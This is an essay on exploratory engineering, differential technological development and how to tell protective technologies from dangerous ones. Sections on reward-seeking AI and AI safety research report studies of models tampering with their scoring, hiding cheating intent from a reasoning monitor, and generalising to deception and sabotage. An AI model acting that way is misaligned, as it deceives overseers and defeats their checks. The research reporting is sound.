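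Supporters could take some comfort from this, and the Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* emphasised the call for experiments. But the committee neither confirmed that the factories would work nor found them impossible. It compared Drexler's work to Tsiolkovsky's and to studies of space elevators, cables that would reach from the ground into orbit. Engineers have built Tsiolkovsky's rockets but never a space elevator, so the comparison doesn't indicate whether molecular manufacturing will be achieved.

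### Atomically precise fabrication today

People can now make several kinds of structure with atomic or nearly atomic precision, but not with anything like Drexler's factory.

Protein design, the route Drexler proposed in 1981, has gone well. David Baker of the University of Washington shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for computational protein design. In 2025 his group reported in *Science* that it had designed working enzymes from scratch, and that their measured structures matched the designs to within about a tenth of a nanometre. However, these enzymes work in water and break a particular kind of chemical bond; they do not build diamond or metal.

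DNA also makes good building material because its strands pair predictably. In 2006 Paul Rothemund showed that short strands could fold a long one into almost any flat shape. Drexler and Pamlin illustrate a later self-assembled structure of about half a million atoms. In 2018 a group in Munich built a DNA arm that electric fields could swing, but the arm is much too flexible to hold a reactive molecule as steadily as Drexler's machines would have to.

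Probes come closest to placing atoms one at a time. The National Research Council reported that by 2006 researchers could cover a silicon surface with hydrogen, remove chosen hydrogen atoms with a sharp tip, and put phosphorus atoms in the gaps. The Australian company Silicon Quantum Computing has developed this method, and in December 2025 described in *Nature* an 11-qubit processor based on phosphorus atoms in silicon. Researchers in Japan had already shown in 2003 that a probe could remove a single silicon atom from a surface and replace it by mechanical force alone. Their work is an example of positional chemistry, although it involved neither diamond nor the tools that Drexler described.

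The remaining gap is enormous. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so a probe placing one atom per second would need over a million billion years to build a gram of diamond. Drexler's plan depends on machines that build more machines, and nobody has used proteins, DNA or probes to make the stiff machinery that the next stage needs. In 2006, the committee estimated that chip-making would reach atomic dimensions in about 40 years if the smallest features kept halving every five years, but warned that this depended on inventions nobody could foresee. Even then, mass-producing fine patterns would not amount to a general-purpose factory.

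### From a possible machine to a changed world

Robin Hanson's main criticism, that we can learn little from a sound design about how soon anyone will build it, also applies to Drexler's claims about society. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson accepts several of Drexler's economic conclusions, such as shorter supply chains and faster retooling, because they follow fairly directly from what the factories could do. He objects to Drexler's predictions about how people will behave.

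Drexler expects that full nanotechnology could give a country a sudden military advantage. Hanson replies that a fast product does not imply a sudden takeover. Jets can circle the world quickly, but the first industrial country could not use them to conquer everyone else, because industry took a long time to produce them. Drexler also thinks people would have less reason to fight once they had enough. Hanson points out that most economists no longer believe people reach a point where they stop wanting more.

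One of Hanson's readers objected that advanced AI might do much of the research and greatly speed it up. This reasonably casts doubt on his estimate of one to three centuries, but it supports his general point, because the date would then depend on who does the research.

### The prediction about reward-seeking AI

In 2011 Ring and Orseau published proofs that some idealised agents would take control of their own reward. Later evidence confirms only part of this prediction. In 2025 METR reported that recent AI models had sometimes tampered with the software that scored or timed their work instead of doing the task properly, and other researchers have documented similar behaviour, known as reward hacking. The idealised agents tamper because they plan ahead to get as much reward as possible, whereas a language model may simply have learned during training that certain tricks earn a high score,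 and it can keep using them after the rewards stop. Programmers had also seen simpler learning systems exploit badly designed scores long before the 2011 proofs. The theory correctly identified a fault to look for, but the evidence does not show that today's systems have it for the reason the theory gives.

### Which cases get counted

The record of exploratory engineering looks better than it should because people remember the designs that somebody eventually built. Suppose engineers publish 20 designs, ten of them sound, and later generations build four of the sound ones. Historians will count those four as successes. The ten unsound designs will mostly remain in old journals with the six sound ones that nobody wanted or could afford, and it will be hard to tell which were sound. The method could then appear never to fail, even though half of its designs were unsound.

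Exploratory engineering has no success rate to compare with those for technology forecasts, because nobody seems to have measured it fairly. That would require collecting all the designs from a certain period before finding out what happened to them, and then having engineers check each one. A few well-documented cases suggest that the method is more reliable for claims that a general kind of machine is possible than for specific designs. They also suggest that designs that use tested components, as Megaroc did, deserve more trust than those that need thousands of new ones.

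Testing the parts of an unbuilt machine can make the design more or less credible. The 2024 results on quantum errors made a large quantum computer more credible, while the fall in oxygen in Biosphere 2 made a small closed colony less credible. A useful test of molecular manufacturing would be to repeat a few of Drexler's diamond-building reactions thousands of times with a probe and count the errors.

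## What does differential technological development propose?

When people learn that a dangerous machine is possible, Bostrom proposes that they get the protective technologies first. He calls this differential technological development (DTD). He has set out the idea in three works, and his wording changed over time.

### From "implementation" to "development"

In 2002 Bostrom defined differential technological development as "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies". He gave priority to beneficial technologies that make other technologies less hazardous. In biology, for example, he wanted to speed up research on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and to delay biological weapons as much as possible. He considered a development that helps attackers and defenders equally to be neutral for security,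 unless it came from a country "we identify as responsible".

He also wanted superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human minds, to arrive early. He argued that people would have to face its dangers eventually, and that it could help them build defences against nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. Nielsen objects that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. He suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as DTD.

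Bostrom returned to the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and the introductory essay *Differential technological development* quotes the central passage. In it, Bostrom argues that a technology's effects depend on who develops it, when and in what circumstances. He concludes that policymakers should pay attention to the relative speed at which different technologies develop.

Bostrom states the principle most fully in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He says people should "retard the development of dangerous and harmful technologies", especially those that raise existential risk, and accelerate the development of beneficial ones, especially those that reduce existential risks from nature or other technologies. He also applies the principle to lesser disasters, such as one that kills at least 15% of the world's population.

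Implementing a technology means putting it to use, while developing it includes the earlier research. Someone who followed the 2002 wording strictly could let research on a dangerous technology continue as long as nobody used the results. The 2019 wording also covers the research. Bostrom probably did not intend to change the policy, since he already used both words in 2002 and cites that paper as the source of the principle.

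The distinction still matters in practice, as the slow replacement of the old ciphers shows. People who want to delay a dangerous technology should start while it is being developed, but those who want to hasten a defence have to keep working until it is in use.

### Bans that leak

The argument for DTD has three steps:

1. If a technology has large commercial potential, it is probably impossible to ban it so completely that nobody develops it.
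2. If research continues, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology can provide.
3. People can still change how fast each technology develops, and so perhaps the order in which technologies arrive.

In 2002 Bostrom limited the claim about bans to a world with many independent powers and little surveillance, and to technologies that need no rare materials or large factories. In 2019 he illustrated it by imagining that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of glass and some metal. A government that learned of this might close university physics departments, but it could not safely explain why. Some of the physicists who lost their jobs would guess the reason, and scientists abroad would discover the method independently.

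Real nuclear weapons are easier to control because they require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom notes that only nine states have them and attributes this partly to treaties.

Nielsen thinks the 2002 paper dismisses imperfect bans too quickly. He compares them to the locks on his house, which would not stop a determined burglar but are still worth having. He suggests that opponents of nuclear power stopped or considerably delayed some nuclear technologies with large commercial potential, mostly by making them expensive to develop.

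This criticism is fair, but it only slightly weakens the case for DTD. A ban that holds for 15 years delays a technology by 15 years, and delaying dangerous technologies is half of what DTD recommends. A leaky ban is inadequate only when people rely on it as permanent protection against something that would be fatal if the ban were breached even once.

### The technological completion conjecture

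The second step is the technological completion conjecture, which Bostrom published in 2009 and repeated in *Superintelligence*. It holds that, unless scientific and technological work "effectively" ceases, people will obtain "all important basic capabilities" that some possible technology could provide.

Sandberg supports it with old ideas that people eventually put into practice. Leonardo da Vinci imagined a flying machine lifted by an airscrew, and helicopters followed a few centuries later. Charles Babbage designed a mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and engineers had built most of it by 1991. But these examples have the same selection problem as the famous successes of exploratory engineering.

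The conjecture would be false if it covered every possible machine. The number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, and resources are finite, so there must be fairly simple machines that nobody will build. Sandberg considers this objection uninteresting because the important question is whether people can obtain the significant capabilities, and a civilisation can fly without building every possible aircraft.

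The conjecture seems hard to refute. It has no deadline, so a supporter can always reply that a missing capability will come later. A supporter can also deny that the capability is "important" or "basic". For example, most countries banned human reproductive cloning after the birth of Dolly the sheep, and the bans appear to have held. Sandberg attributes this to very low demand. A supporter could say that cloning is not important enough to count, or that somebody will do it eventually.

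The best evidence against the conjecture would be a capability that people knew how to obtain and strongly wanted, but went without for many centuries while other research continued. Modern science is too young to provide such a case, so the conjecture is a working assumption rather than an established law.

Sandberg also describes a weaker version, in which an advanced civilisation can obtain any capability it wants but need not do so. This is easier to believe but less alarming, since people could always have the ability to build a terrible weapon and never build it. He thinks the dangers implied by the conjecture are a good reason for people to work together to stop it from coming true.

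The case for DTD holds whether or not the conjecture is true. If the conjecture is false, people may be able to avoid some dangers permanently, which makes delay more valuable. If it is true, people will eventually have the defences as well as the dangers, as long as the defences are possible, but they can still change how long they live with a danger before they have a defence against it.

The conjecture matters mainly because some people take it to show that steering is pointless. In the passage that *Differential technological development* quotes, Bostrom describes scientists who oppose cuts to risky research by arguing that somebody else will do the work anyway. He observes that they almost never use this argument against more funding, although it would apply just as well. In 2019 he added that a scientist's efforts would be a waste of time and money if they did not change when a discovery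 was made.

### How much of the order can change?

Some technologies cannot be built until others exist. A telescope needs clear glass, and in 1714 Emanuel Swedenborg observed that a heavier-than-air flying machine would need a motor powerful enough for its weight. But Sandberg argues that many technologies develop slowly and independently of one another, so their order depends a good deal on circumstance. Some ideas, such as semaphore systems for sending messages over long distances, were known long before anyone put enough effort into developing them.

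The order in which technologies are developed can have lasting effects, because an early technology attracts investment, sets technical standards and influences the law, which can make it hard for later rivals to compete. Sandberg describes the completion conjecture as in a sense denying that such early choices matter in the long run, but the two ideas are compatible if early choices influence events for several decades. That could be long enough to prevent a catastrophe from which nobody would recover.

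A harder problem is that people often need to know something about an attack before they can design a defence. Cryptographers got that knowledge early from Shor's algorithm, but with a new virus, the same research may both reveal the danger and make a vaccine possible.

Bostrom allows for such links when he compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. In the simplest version, the colour of every ball is a complete surprise, and he admits that DTD would then make no sense. He therefore supposes that each ball's texture gives some clue to its colour, and that elastic bands join some of the balls, so that pulling out one drags others with it. *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković's reply, proposes mapping possible technologies to show in advance where the dangerous ones lie.

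### Safety, defensive and substitute technologies

In a 2022 paper, Jonas Sandbrink, Hamish Hobbs, Jacob Swett, Allan Dafoe and Sandberg distinguish three kinds of protective technology. Examples from research on viruses show the difference:

- A safety technology modifies the dangerous technology itself. Researchers who alter a virus could give it a deliberate weakness, so that an escape would do less harm.
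- A defensive technology protects people without modifying the danger. A vaccine against a whole family of viruses would do this.
- A substitute technology provides the same benefit with less risk. Some researchers have proposed vaccines for wild animals that spread from one animal to the next as live viruses. A method of delivery that used no virus could do the same job more safely.

The categories overlap. Sandberg counts seat belts and airbags as defensive because they leave the basic technology of the car unchanged, but someone else might call them safety technologies.

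The distinction is still useful because it shows whose cooperation each kind requires. A safety technology works only if the people in charge of the dangerous technology adopt it. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with coded locks to reduce the risk of misuse. According to Sandberg, the military resented the locks, was slow to install them, and may have set the codes to a row of zeros. A vaccine, by contrast, can protect people whatever the laboratory does. Users will switch to a substitute only if it is cheap and good enough, and it reduces risk only if they then give up the original.

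Sandbrink's group took clean energy as their model because it shows that the timing of one technology can limit the harm from another. In *Risk-sensitive innovation*, the published version of the paper, Sandbrink (2024) says that the approach requires people to anticipate or identify a technology's effects and to influence its timing, and concludes that both are sometimes possible.

### The ten-year gap

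Suppose that a dangerous technology arrives ten years before the defence against it, and that each undefended year brings a 1% chance of catastrophe. The chance of getting through one year safely is 0.99, so the chance of getting through all ten is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904. The chance of a catastrophe is therefore about 9.6%. For an annual chance p and a gap of g years, the formula is:

Chance of catastrophe = 1 − (1 − p)^g

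The table shows what happens if people change the dates.

| Change | Danger arrives | Defence arrives | Undefended years | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2040 | 2050 | 10 | 9.6% |
| Defence five years earlier | 2040 | 2045 | 5 | 4.9% |
| Danger five years later | 2045 | 2050 | 5 | 4.9% |
| Both five years later | 2045 | 2055 | 10 | 9.6% |
| Danger five years later, defence five years earlier | 2045 | 2045 | 0 | 0% |

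Delaying or hastening both technologies changes when the catastrophe would happen but not how likely it is. *Differential technological development* quotes Paul Christiano, who makes a similar point about progress in general. If the world of 1800 had magically become the world of 1900, people would have had a better century, but in the long run the same things would have happened 100 years sooner.

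Even a small change in the gap can be valuable. Delaying the danger by one month would reduce the chance of catastrophe by about 0.08 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill 15% of today's population, about 1.2 billion people, the delay would save about 900,000 lives on average. The 1% is invented, so the number of lives saved is too, but the calculation shows why Bostrom thinks a shift of a month could be important.

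The example's most important assumption is that people can move one date without moving the other. If nobody can start work on the defence until the danger exists, and the work then takes ten years, delaying the danger also delays the defence and the chance stays at 9.6%. If delaying the danger by five years delays the defence by two and a half, the gap shrinks only to 7.5 years and the chance falls to about 7.3%.

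The example also assumes that the defence is perfect and that everyone has it at once. Suppose the defence only cuts the annual chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.2%. Over the first 50 years after the danger arrives, the total chance would be about 16.5%. Bringing the defence forward by five years would lower this to about 13.1%, a smaller gain than in the table.

The annual risk is also unlikely to stay constant at 1%. In 2002 Bostrom warned that once many people share a technology, stopping its further spread is extremely hard, so the later undefended years may be the most dangerous. If the risk is 0.2% in the first year and rises by 0.2 percentage points each year, the total risk over ten undefended years is about 10.5%. Developing the defence five years earlier would reduce it to 3%.

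Delaying the danger and hastening the defence both give 4.9%, but they are not equally attractive. Delay postpones whatever good the dangerous technology would have done, and it works only if almost everyone who could develop the technology holds back. Sandberg points out that a single willing funder may be enough to start work on a defence. But the defence might bring dangers of its own, which the example leaves out.

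Finally, the example assumes that a defence is possible. Without one, a 1% annual chance adds up to about 63% over a century, and delaying the danger only changes when that century begins. Bostrom accepts that DTD alone cannot solve the problem of dangers that persist because defending is much harder than attacking. For these he turns to much stronger policing and global governance, though he acknowledges that both could have serious downsides.

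### Three related ideas

Under the precautionary principle, people should not wait for full scientific certainty before they act against a serious threat. Stronger versions require developers to prove that a technology is safe before they release it. Bostrom accepts a modest form of the principle but warns that rules about who bears the burden of proof can easily become too simple. Under a strong precautionary rule, each new technology is allowed only if it is safe enough, whereas DTD involves comparing the orders in which technologies could arrive. DTD can therefore favour building something risky sooner if it would protect people from something worse. Bostrom's case for early superintelligence has this form, and a strong precautionary rule would probably forbid building it.

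Responsible innovation is an approach to research policy in which scientists, funders and the public try to anticipate a technology's effects and shape it accordingly. Sandberg says it already provides ways to assess particular technologies and projects. DTD adds the question of how a portfolio of technologies will interact. But DTD covers only risk, whereas people who practise responsible innovation may also ask whether a new vaccine will be affordable or who had a say in its design. Sandbrink's group therefore presented DTD in 2022 as a way to generate options that policymakers would then judge on broader grounds.

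Differential progress is a broader concept than DTD, and Convergence Analysis, a group that studies existential risk, traces its development. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that making advanced AI safe also depends on solving problems in philosophy and decision theory. They proposed "differential intellectual progress", which favours ideas that reduce risk over ideas that increase it and includes DTD as a special case. Brian Tomasik used this concept to suggest speeding up the social sciences relative to technology as a whole. His suggestion does not fit easily within DTD, which compares technologies only with one another.

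Convergence Analysis then removes the word "intellectual", so that differential progress covers any lasting change that affects risk. Examples might include the spread of democracy or pacifism, although the group does not claim to know that either reduces risk. How much this adds to DTD depends on what counts as technology. Convergence Analysis believes Bostrom uses the word narrowly, but in 2019 he explicitly included institutional designs, ideologies and scientific ideas. Under that definition, DTD already covers many of the same changes.

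An action can be worthwhile for reasons other than reducing catastrophic risk. Convergence Analysis gives the example of mosquito nets, which are worth distributing because they save children from malaria, whatever their effect on the risks facing humanity. Slowing a technology that would greatly improve people's lives but carries a tiny risk could be a mistake, even though it would count as differential progress.

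## Can anyone tell in advance which technologies reduce risk?

Differential technological development (DTD) works only if people can tell protective technologies from dangerous ones, often before either exists. Nielsen doubts that anyone can do this reliably for new technologies, but finds it easier for those already in use. He gives fire-resistant building materials and aircraft safety engineering as clear examples of DTD.

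Even these need some care. Builders used asbestos for decades because it does not burn, and its fibres turned out to cause lung cancer.

### Five disputed technologies

A country has a second-strike capability if it can still retaliate after a nuclear attack. Its missiles are meant to deter attacks, but they look offensive because they can destroy cities. Nielsen thinks that whether the capability counts as defensive may depend on the country's institutions, its military doctrine and how easily it could use the same missiles to strike first.

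Many analysts thought that Ronald Reagan's "Star Wars" missile shield would make nuclear war more likely, even though it looked defensive. Suppose two countries have 1,000 warheads each, and one builds a shield that stops 80% of incoming warheads. If the other country fires all 1,000 of its warheads, 200 get through, which is still a catastrophe. But if the shield's owner attacks first and destroys 90% of the other side's warheads, 100 are left for retaliation and only 20 get through. The shield therefore helps a country most if it starts the war. The other side knows this and may be tempted to strike early.

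A brain–computer interface connects a person's brain directly to a machine. Some people expect it to strengthen human thinking and help people keep up with advanced AI. It might also let companies or governments influence what users think.

Vaccines are easier to classify, and Nielsen believes they clearly reduce risk on balance. But an army that had vaccinated its own soldiers could release the disease, and a government could withhold a vaccine from a group it wanted to harm.

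Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate, for example by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Supporters see it as a defence against global warming, while the climate scientist Alan Robock warns that it could disrupt the Indian monsoon and the food supply that depends on it. Nielsen reads Bostrom's 2019 paper as treating geoengineering as obviously dangerous, but in the sentence Nielsen quotes, Bostrom warns only against forms that would let individuals drastically change the climate on their own.

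People disagree about missile shields because they disagree about how frightened governments would behave. With vaccines and geoengineering, much depends on who controls the technology. It is therefore better for a funder to ask who would own a particular geoengineering system and who could copy it. Asking whether geoengineering in general is protective is unlikely to produce a useful answer.

### A list of protective technologies from 2002

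In 2002 Bostrom named superintelligence, intelligence augmentation, information technology and surveillance as technologies that could reduce many different risks. He argued that the last three could make people smarter or regulations easier to enforce, and saw a strong initial case for pursuing them as vigorously as possible.

Surveillance could help the police find someone building a weapon or help a dictator find opponents. Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk by default, but Bostrom took it seriously as a form of protection in 2019, when he weighed the risks and benefits of watching everyone all the time.

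Opinion on superintelligence has changed more. Nielsen wonders whether people simply approve of whatever might reduce the danger they hear most about, which in 2002 was nanotechnology. Another, better reason for the change is that AI has advanced quickly since then, while molecular factories still seem distant. Bostrom's case for early superintelligence relied partly on the danger from nanotechnology, so his classification depended on a forecast of which danger was closer. There is now less reason to accept the dangers of superintelligence to escape those of nanotechnology.

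The question is still open. Nielsen is coming to think that people may need superintelligence to develop protective technologies, and he finds that unsettling.

### The Soviet theory behind stealth aircraft

In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied how objects reflect radar. According to Sandberg, Ufimtsev heard that his work had no significant military or economic value, and the military censors saw no reason to stop him from publishing it openly. His book appeared in Moscow in 1962.

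A radar wave that hits a metal surface makes electric currents flow in it, and these currents send waves back to the radar. An older method of calculation, physical optics, treats the current at each point as if the surface around it were flat and endless, which is wrong near an edge. IEEE's *Physical theory of diffraction* explains that Ufimtsev's theory accounts for the currents that the older method leaves out. This matters for an aircraft made of flat panels, because the tilted panels reflect most of the wave away from the radar and much of what returns comes from the edges.

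The US Air Force had the book translated in 1971. Engineers at the aircraft company Northrop had asked for the translation, according to *#BookReview*, From Balloons to Drones' review of Peter Westwick's history of stealth, but their rivals at Lockheed used it too. Lockheed Martin's *Denys Overholser* (2026) describes how Overholser, a Lockheed engineer, came across the translation in the mid-1970s and realised he could predict an aircraft's radar reflections before it was built. His work led to a computer program called ECHO 1. Because of the program's limitations, the designers gave the resulting stealth aircraft, the F-117, flat surfaces.

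Ben Rich, who ran the Lockheed laboratory, acknowledged the debt in his memoirs, according to The Moscow Times' *Soviet Scientist Unlocked the Secret of Stealth*. *History of Stealth Aircraft* (Greenspun, 2016) quotes Rich calling Overholser's find the "Rosetta Stone breakthrough" for stealth.

The censors' mistake is easier to see now than in 1962. *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies*, a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces stealth to several lines of research, including materials that absorb radar. The Americans also had a new reason to pursue stealth, because Soviet-made air defences had destroyed many American-made aircraft in Vietnam and in the 1973 Arab–Israeli war. The theory became valuable to a military designer only when the research and the need coincided, and by then the Soviet authorities could not withdraw it.

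We can't infer from one famous mistake how often censors are wrong, since nobody remembers the papers they cleared that led to nothing. It is also still unclear whether stealth made the world more dangerous. Aircraft that radar cannot easily detect make a surprise attack easier, but they also make a threat to retaliate more credible.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge described a general form of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's development, people could control it but do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

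Genus and Stirling complain that writers on responsible innovation often cite Collingridge's dilemma but rarely engage with the rest of his work. Collingridge assumed that people would make mistakes, and instead of urging them to try harder to predict the future, he wanted them to prefer technologies that let them discover mistakes quickly and correct them cheaply.

He studied nuclear power, high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. He found that technologies are hard to correct when they take a long time to build, come in large units, need a lot of capital and depend on specialised infrastructure. For example, a country that spends ten years building one huge power station may discover a design fault only after it has spent all the money. If it builds ten small ones one after another, it may find the fault in the first, after spending a tenth as much.

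This advice can help a funder choose between protective technologies. Indoor air filters and self-spreading vaccines might both limit an epidemic, but people can switch off a filter and cannot recall a vaccine once it is spreading.

The advice is much less help with existential risks, because people can learn from a mistake only if they survive it. Genus and Stirling note that proceeding in small steps may also be too slow for problems such as climate change. They add that Collingridge wanted the people whom a technology affects to have a say, but did not explain how to decide who those people are.

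### When people can foresee the effects

Sandberg admits that judgements about future technologies are often unreliable, but argues that some are much easier than others. He gives three conditions that help:

- The risk comes from a defining feature of the technology. People could tell that nuclear weapons would be more destructive than ordinary bombs long before anyone built one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones.
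- The technology improves in small steps, so people can learn from earlier versions. The steadily falling cost of reading DNA, for instance, suggests that it will become almost impossible to keep one's genome private.
- The technology spreads slowly or unevenly, which gives people time to observe its effects and respond, as they did with cars.

Leaded petrol and CFC refrigerants, two cases Sandberg does not use, test these conditions. The American engineer Thomas Midgley developed both in the 1920s.

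Leaded petrol met the first condition, since physicians had known for centuries that lead is poisonous. Several workers who made the additive died in 1924, and public health scientists warned against putting it into city air. Yet companies went on selling leaded petrol for decades. One reason was what Genus and Stirling call the "Kehoe" problem, after Robert Kehoe, the leading authority on lead in the environment in the 1930s. His findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Some experts had foreseen the harm, but the authorities believed others.

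CFCs are a harder case. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to CFCs (Nielsen 2024, *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology*). Anyone practising differential technological development in 1930 would probably have approved, because CFCs did the same job without poisoning anyone or catching fire.

Chlorofluorocarbons were safe in a kitchen because they hardly react with anything. For the same reason, they last long enough to drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. The risk did come from their defining feature, but chemists did not work this out until 1974. The first condition is therefore useful only when people already understand how the harm would happen.

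CFCs also spread slowly, over about four decades, but this gave little warning because the damage appeared late. Scientists reported the ozone hole in 1985, and governments agreed to restrict CFCs two years later. Slow spread helps only if the harm shows up soon after people start using the technology, a condition missing from Sandberg's list.

Du Pont, the world's largest maker of CFCs, had begun looking for substitutes more than ten years before the switch, and Nielsen credits this search with making the company willing to support the change. Collingridge would have recognised the value of keeping another option open. The main substitutes, HFCs, do not damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce them as well.

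### The balance between attack and defence

A technology that helps attackers and defenders equally is not always neutral for security, contrary to Bostrom's claim. In 2019 Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who study AI governance, described conflicts in which growing effort on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. For example, when both armies are small, the attacker can go through a gap in a long border, but if both grow large enough, the defender can guard the whole border.

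Software can work in the same way. Suppose a program has 100 security flaws. The attacker and the defender each find a share p of them, independently of each other, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. The average number of flaws that the attacker knows about and can still use is:

100 × p × (1 − p)

| Share of flaws each side finds | Average number the attacker can use | Chance of at least one |
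|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

If a single flaw is enough for a break-in, the defender is not reasonably safe until it has found almost all of them. A tool that raised the share of flaws each side finds from 10% to 50% would therefore help the attacker, while one that raised it from 50% to 99% would help the defender.

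The example assumes that everyone installs the repairs and that programmers add no new flaws. In practice, a hospital may take months to install a repair, and attackers can study the repair to learn what the flaw was. So the balance also depends on how quickly a defence reaches the people who need it.

Extra effort does not always favour the defender in the end. A finished computer program has a limited number of flaws, but someone making a dangerous biological virus can choose from an enormous number of designs. A vaccine against one virus may not work against another, so defences that work against many viruses, such as masks and air filters, are less likely to fall behind new designs. Cost can also favour the attacker. If an extra warhead is cheaper than the interceptors needed to stop it, a country can overwhelm a missile shield while spending less than its opponent.

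### Does AI safety research also make AI more capable?

Sandberg considers AI a very clear case for DTD, because he thinks disaster is likely if powerful AI arrives before anyone knows how to make it safe. Nielsen agrees that successful safety research would count as DTD, but he argues that some safety research has plausibly brought superintelligence closer.

The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare answers from a language model, and developers train the model to give the kind of answer people prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the technique. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, a model more than 100 times as large. The technique reduced some kinds of harmful output, but it also made language models far more useful, which attracted customers and investment.

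One reply is that companies would have developed the technique anyway. Nielsen lists it among the safety improvements that companies make partly because the market rewards them. If this is right, safety researchers did less harm than critics claim, but they also did less good.

Even measuring safety separately from ability can be hard. In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues combined each language model's results on several ability tests into one score, then compared that score with the model's results on safety tests. On many of the safety tests, including a popular one for truthfulness, the more capable models did better. A company could therefore report progress on safety when it had only built a more capable model.

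Work from 2025 shows that the effect on risk depends on the technique and how far developers take it. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks, had a second model read its written reasoning, and penalised the first when that reasoning showed that it meant to cheat. A little of this training made the model more capable and better behaved. With more training, it learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating.

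Later that year, researchers at Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage work in other situations. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Changing the instructions this way reduces a danger without making the model a better programmer, so it is closer to a purely protective result.

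A safety project that speeds up AI can still reduce risk. If it brings a reliable safety method forward by twelve months and powerful AI by three, the time people spend with powerful AI but without that method shrinks by nine months. If it brings the method forward by only two months, that time grows by one month. Nobody can yet measure either effect well, so the dispute continues.

AI companies often argue that they must build more capable systems to learn how to make them safe. Nielsen accepts this argument for a company's own systems. But he expects building them to be destabilising, because it also leads to more capable systems that nobody has made safe.

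### What a funder can do

A funder can misclassify some projects and still do good overall, as long as the benefits of the protective projects outweigh the damage from the harmful ones. If a harmful project does three times as much damage as a protective one does good, the funder has to be right more than 75% of the time.

Nielsen recommends independent evaluations from a variety of sources. Sandberg also sees value in having many evaluators, but one willing funder is enough to start a project, whether it is good or harmful. If each of ten funders has an independent 10% chance of mistakenly funding a harmful project, there is a 65% chance that at least one will fund it.

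A funder can reduce this danger by asking several judges and following the majority. If each of five judges has a 20% chance of being wrong, the majority will be wrong only about 6% of the time. This works only if the judges make their mistakes independently. Five experts who have read the same papers, or who all earn their living from the technology, may be wrong together, as the history of leaded petrol suggests.

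Nielsen also wants people to review regularly whether a line of work still counts as DTD. Refrigerants show why, since each replacement brought its own danger. A review is useful only while the funder can still act on it, so it makes sense to pay in stages and to review sensitive results before researchers publish them. Nielsen suggests that prediction markets might help. They would be most useful for questions that people can settle within a few years, such as how quickly hospitals install security patches.

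The most cautious policy is to fund only clear cases. By Sandberg's criteria, these are technologies that act directly on the danger and have few other uses or indirect effects. Air filters and ciphers that resist quantum computers qualify, but surveillance, brain–computer interfaces and superintelligence do not.

This policy would avoid many mistakes, but also exclude some technologies that matter most to people who worry about existential risk. Nielsen is tempted to wait until such a risk is imminent or well understood, but by then there may be no time to build a defence. A funder who does not want to wait could support small projects that are easy to stop, and accept that some will turn out to be mistakes.

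## Why do these methods seem foreign to working scientists?

Anyone trying to tell protective technologies from dangerous ones needs help from the scientists who work on them. Supporters of technology forecasting, exploratory engineering and differential technological development (DTD) often claim that these scientists find the methods foreign, but nobody seems to have surveyed scientists about them. The closest evidence comes from surveys about the misuse of biology and the risks of AI.

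### What surveys of scientists show

In 2007 the National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) surveyed AAAS members in the life sciences about dual-use research. According to *Survey samples life scientists' views on 'dual use' research and bioterrorism* (2009), a news release about the results, most respondents thought it unlikely that such research would help anyone carry out a biological attack within five years. But some had already ended collaborations, dropped projects or kept results to themselves because of the danger, although no rule required it. The committee that wrote the report had expected fewer to do so.

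These scientists were voluntarily holding back risky work, which is close to the half of DTD that delays dangerous technologies. The survey cannot show how common this was. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, give the survey's response rate as 15.7%, and the committee warned against generalising to all American life scientists. People who worried about misuse may have been more willing to answer.

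*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, about two-thirds of them academics. The table shows the share who had never heard of each concept or had only heard of it. The first three concepts come from AI safety and the other two from machine learning in general.

| Concept | Meaning | All respondents | Academics |
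|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment | making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight | supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence | the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as self-preservation | 63% | 70% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data | 43% | 26% |
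| Markov random fields | a way to represent how many uncertain quantities depend on one another | 41% | 44% |

Many respondents also did not know standard ideas from machine learning, so part of the gap is ordinary specialisation. 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so many seem to share the concern without knowing the vocabulary.

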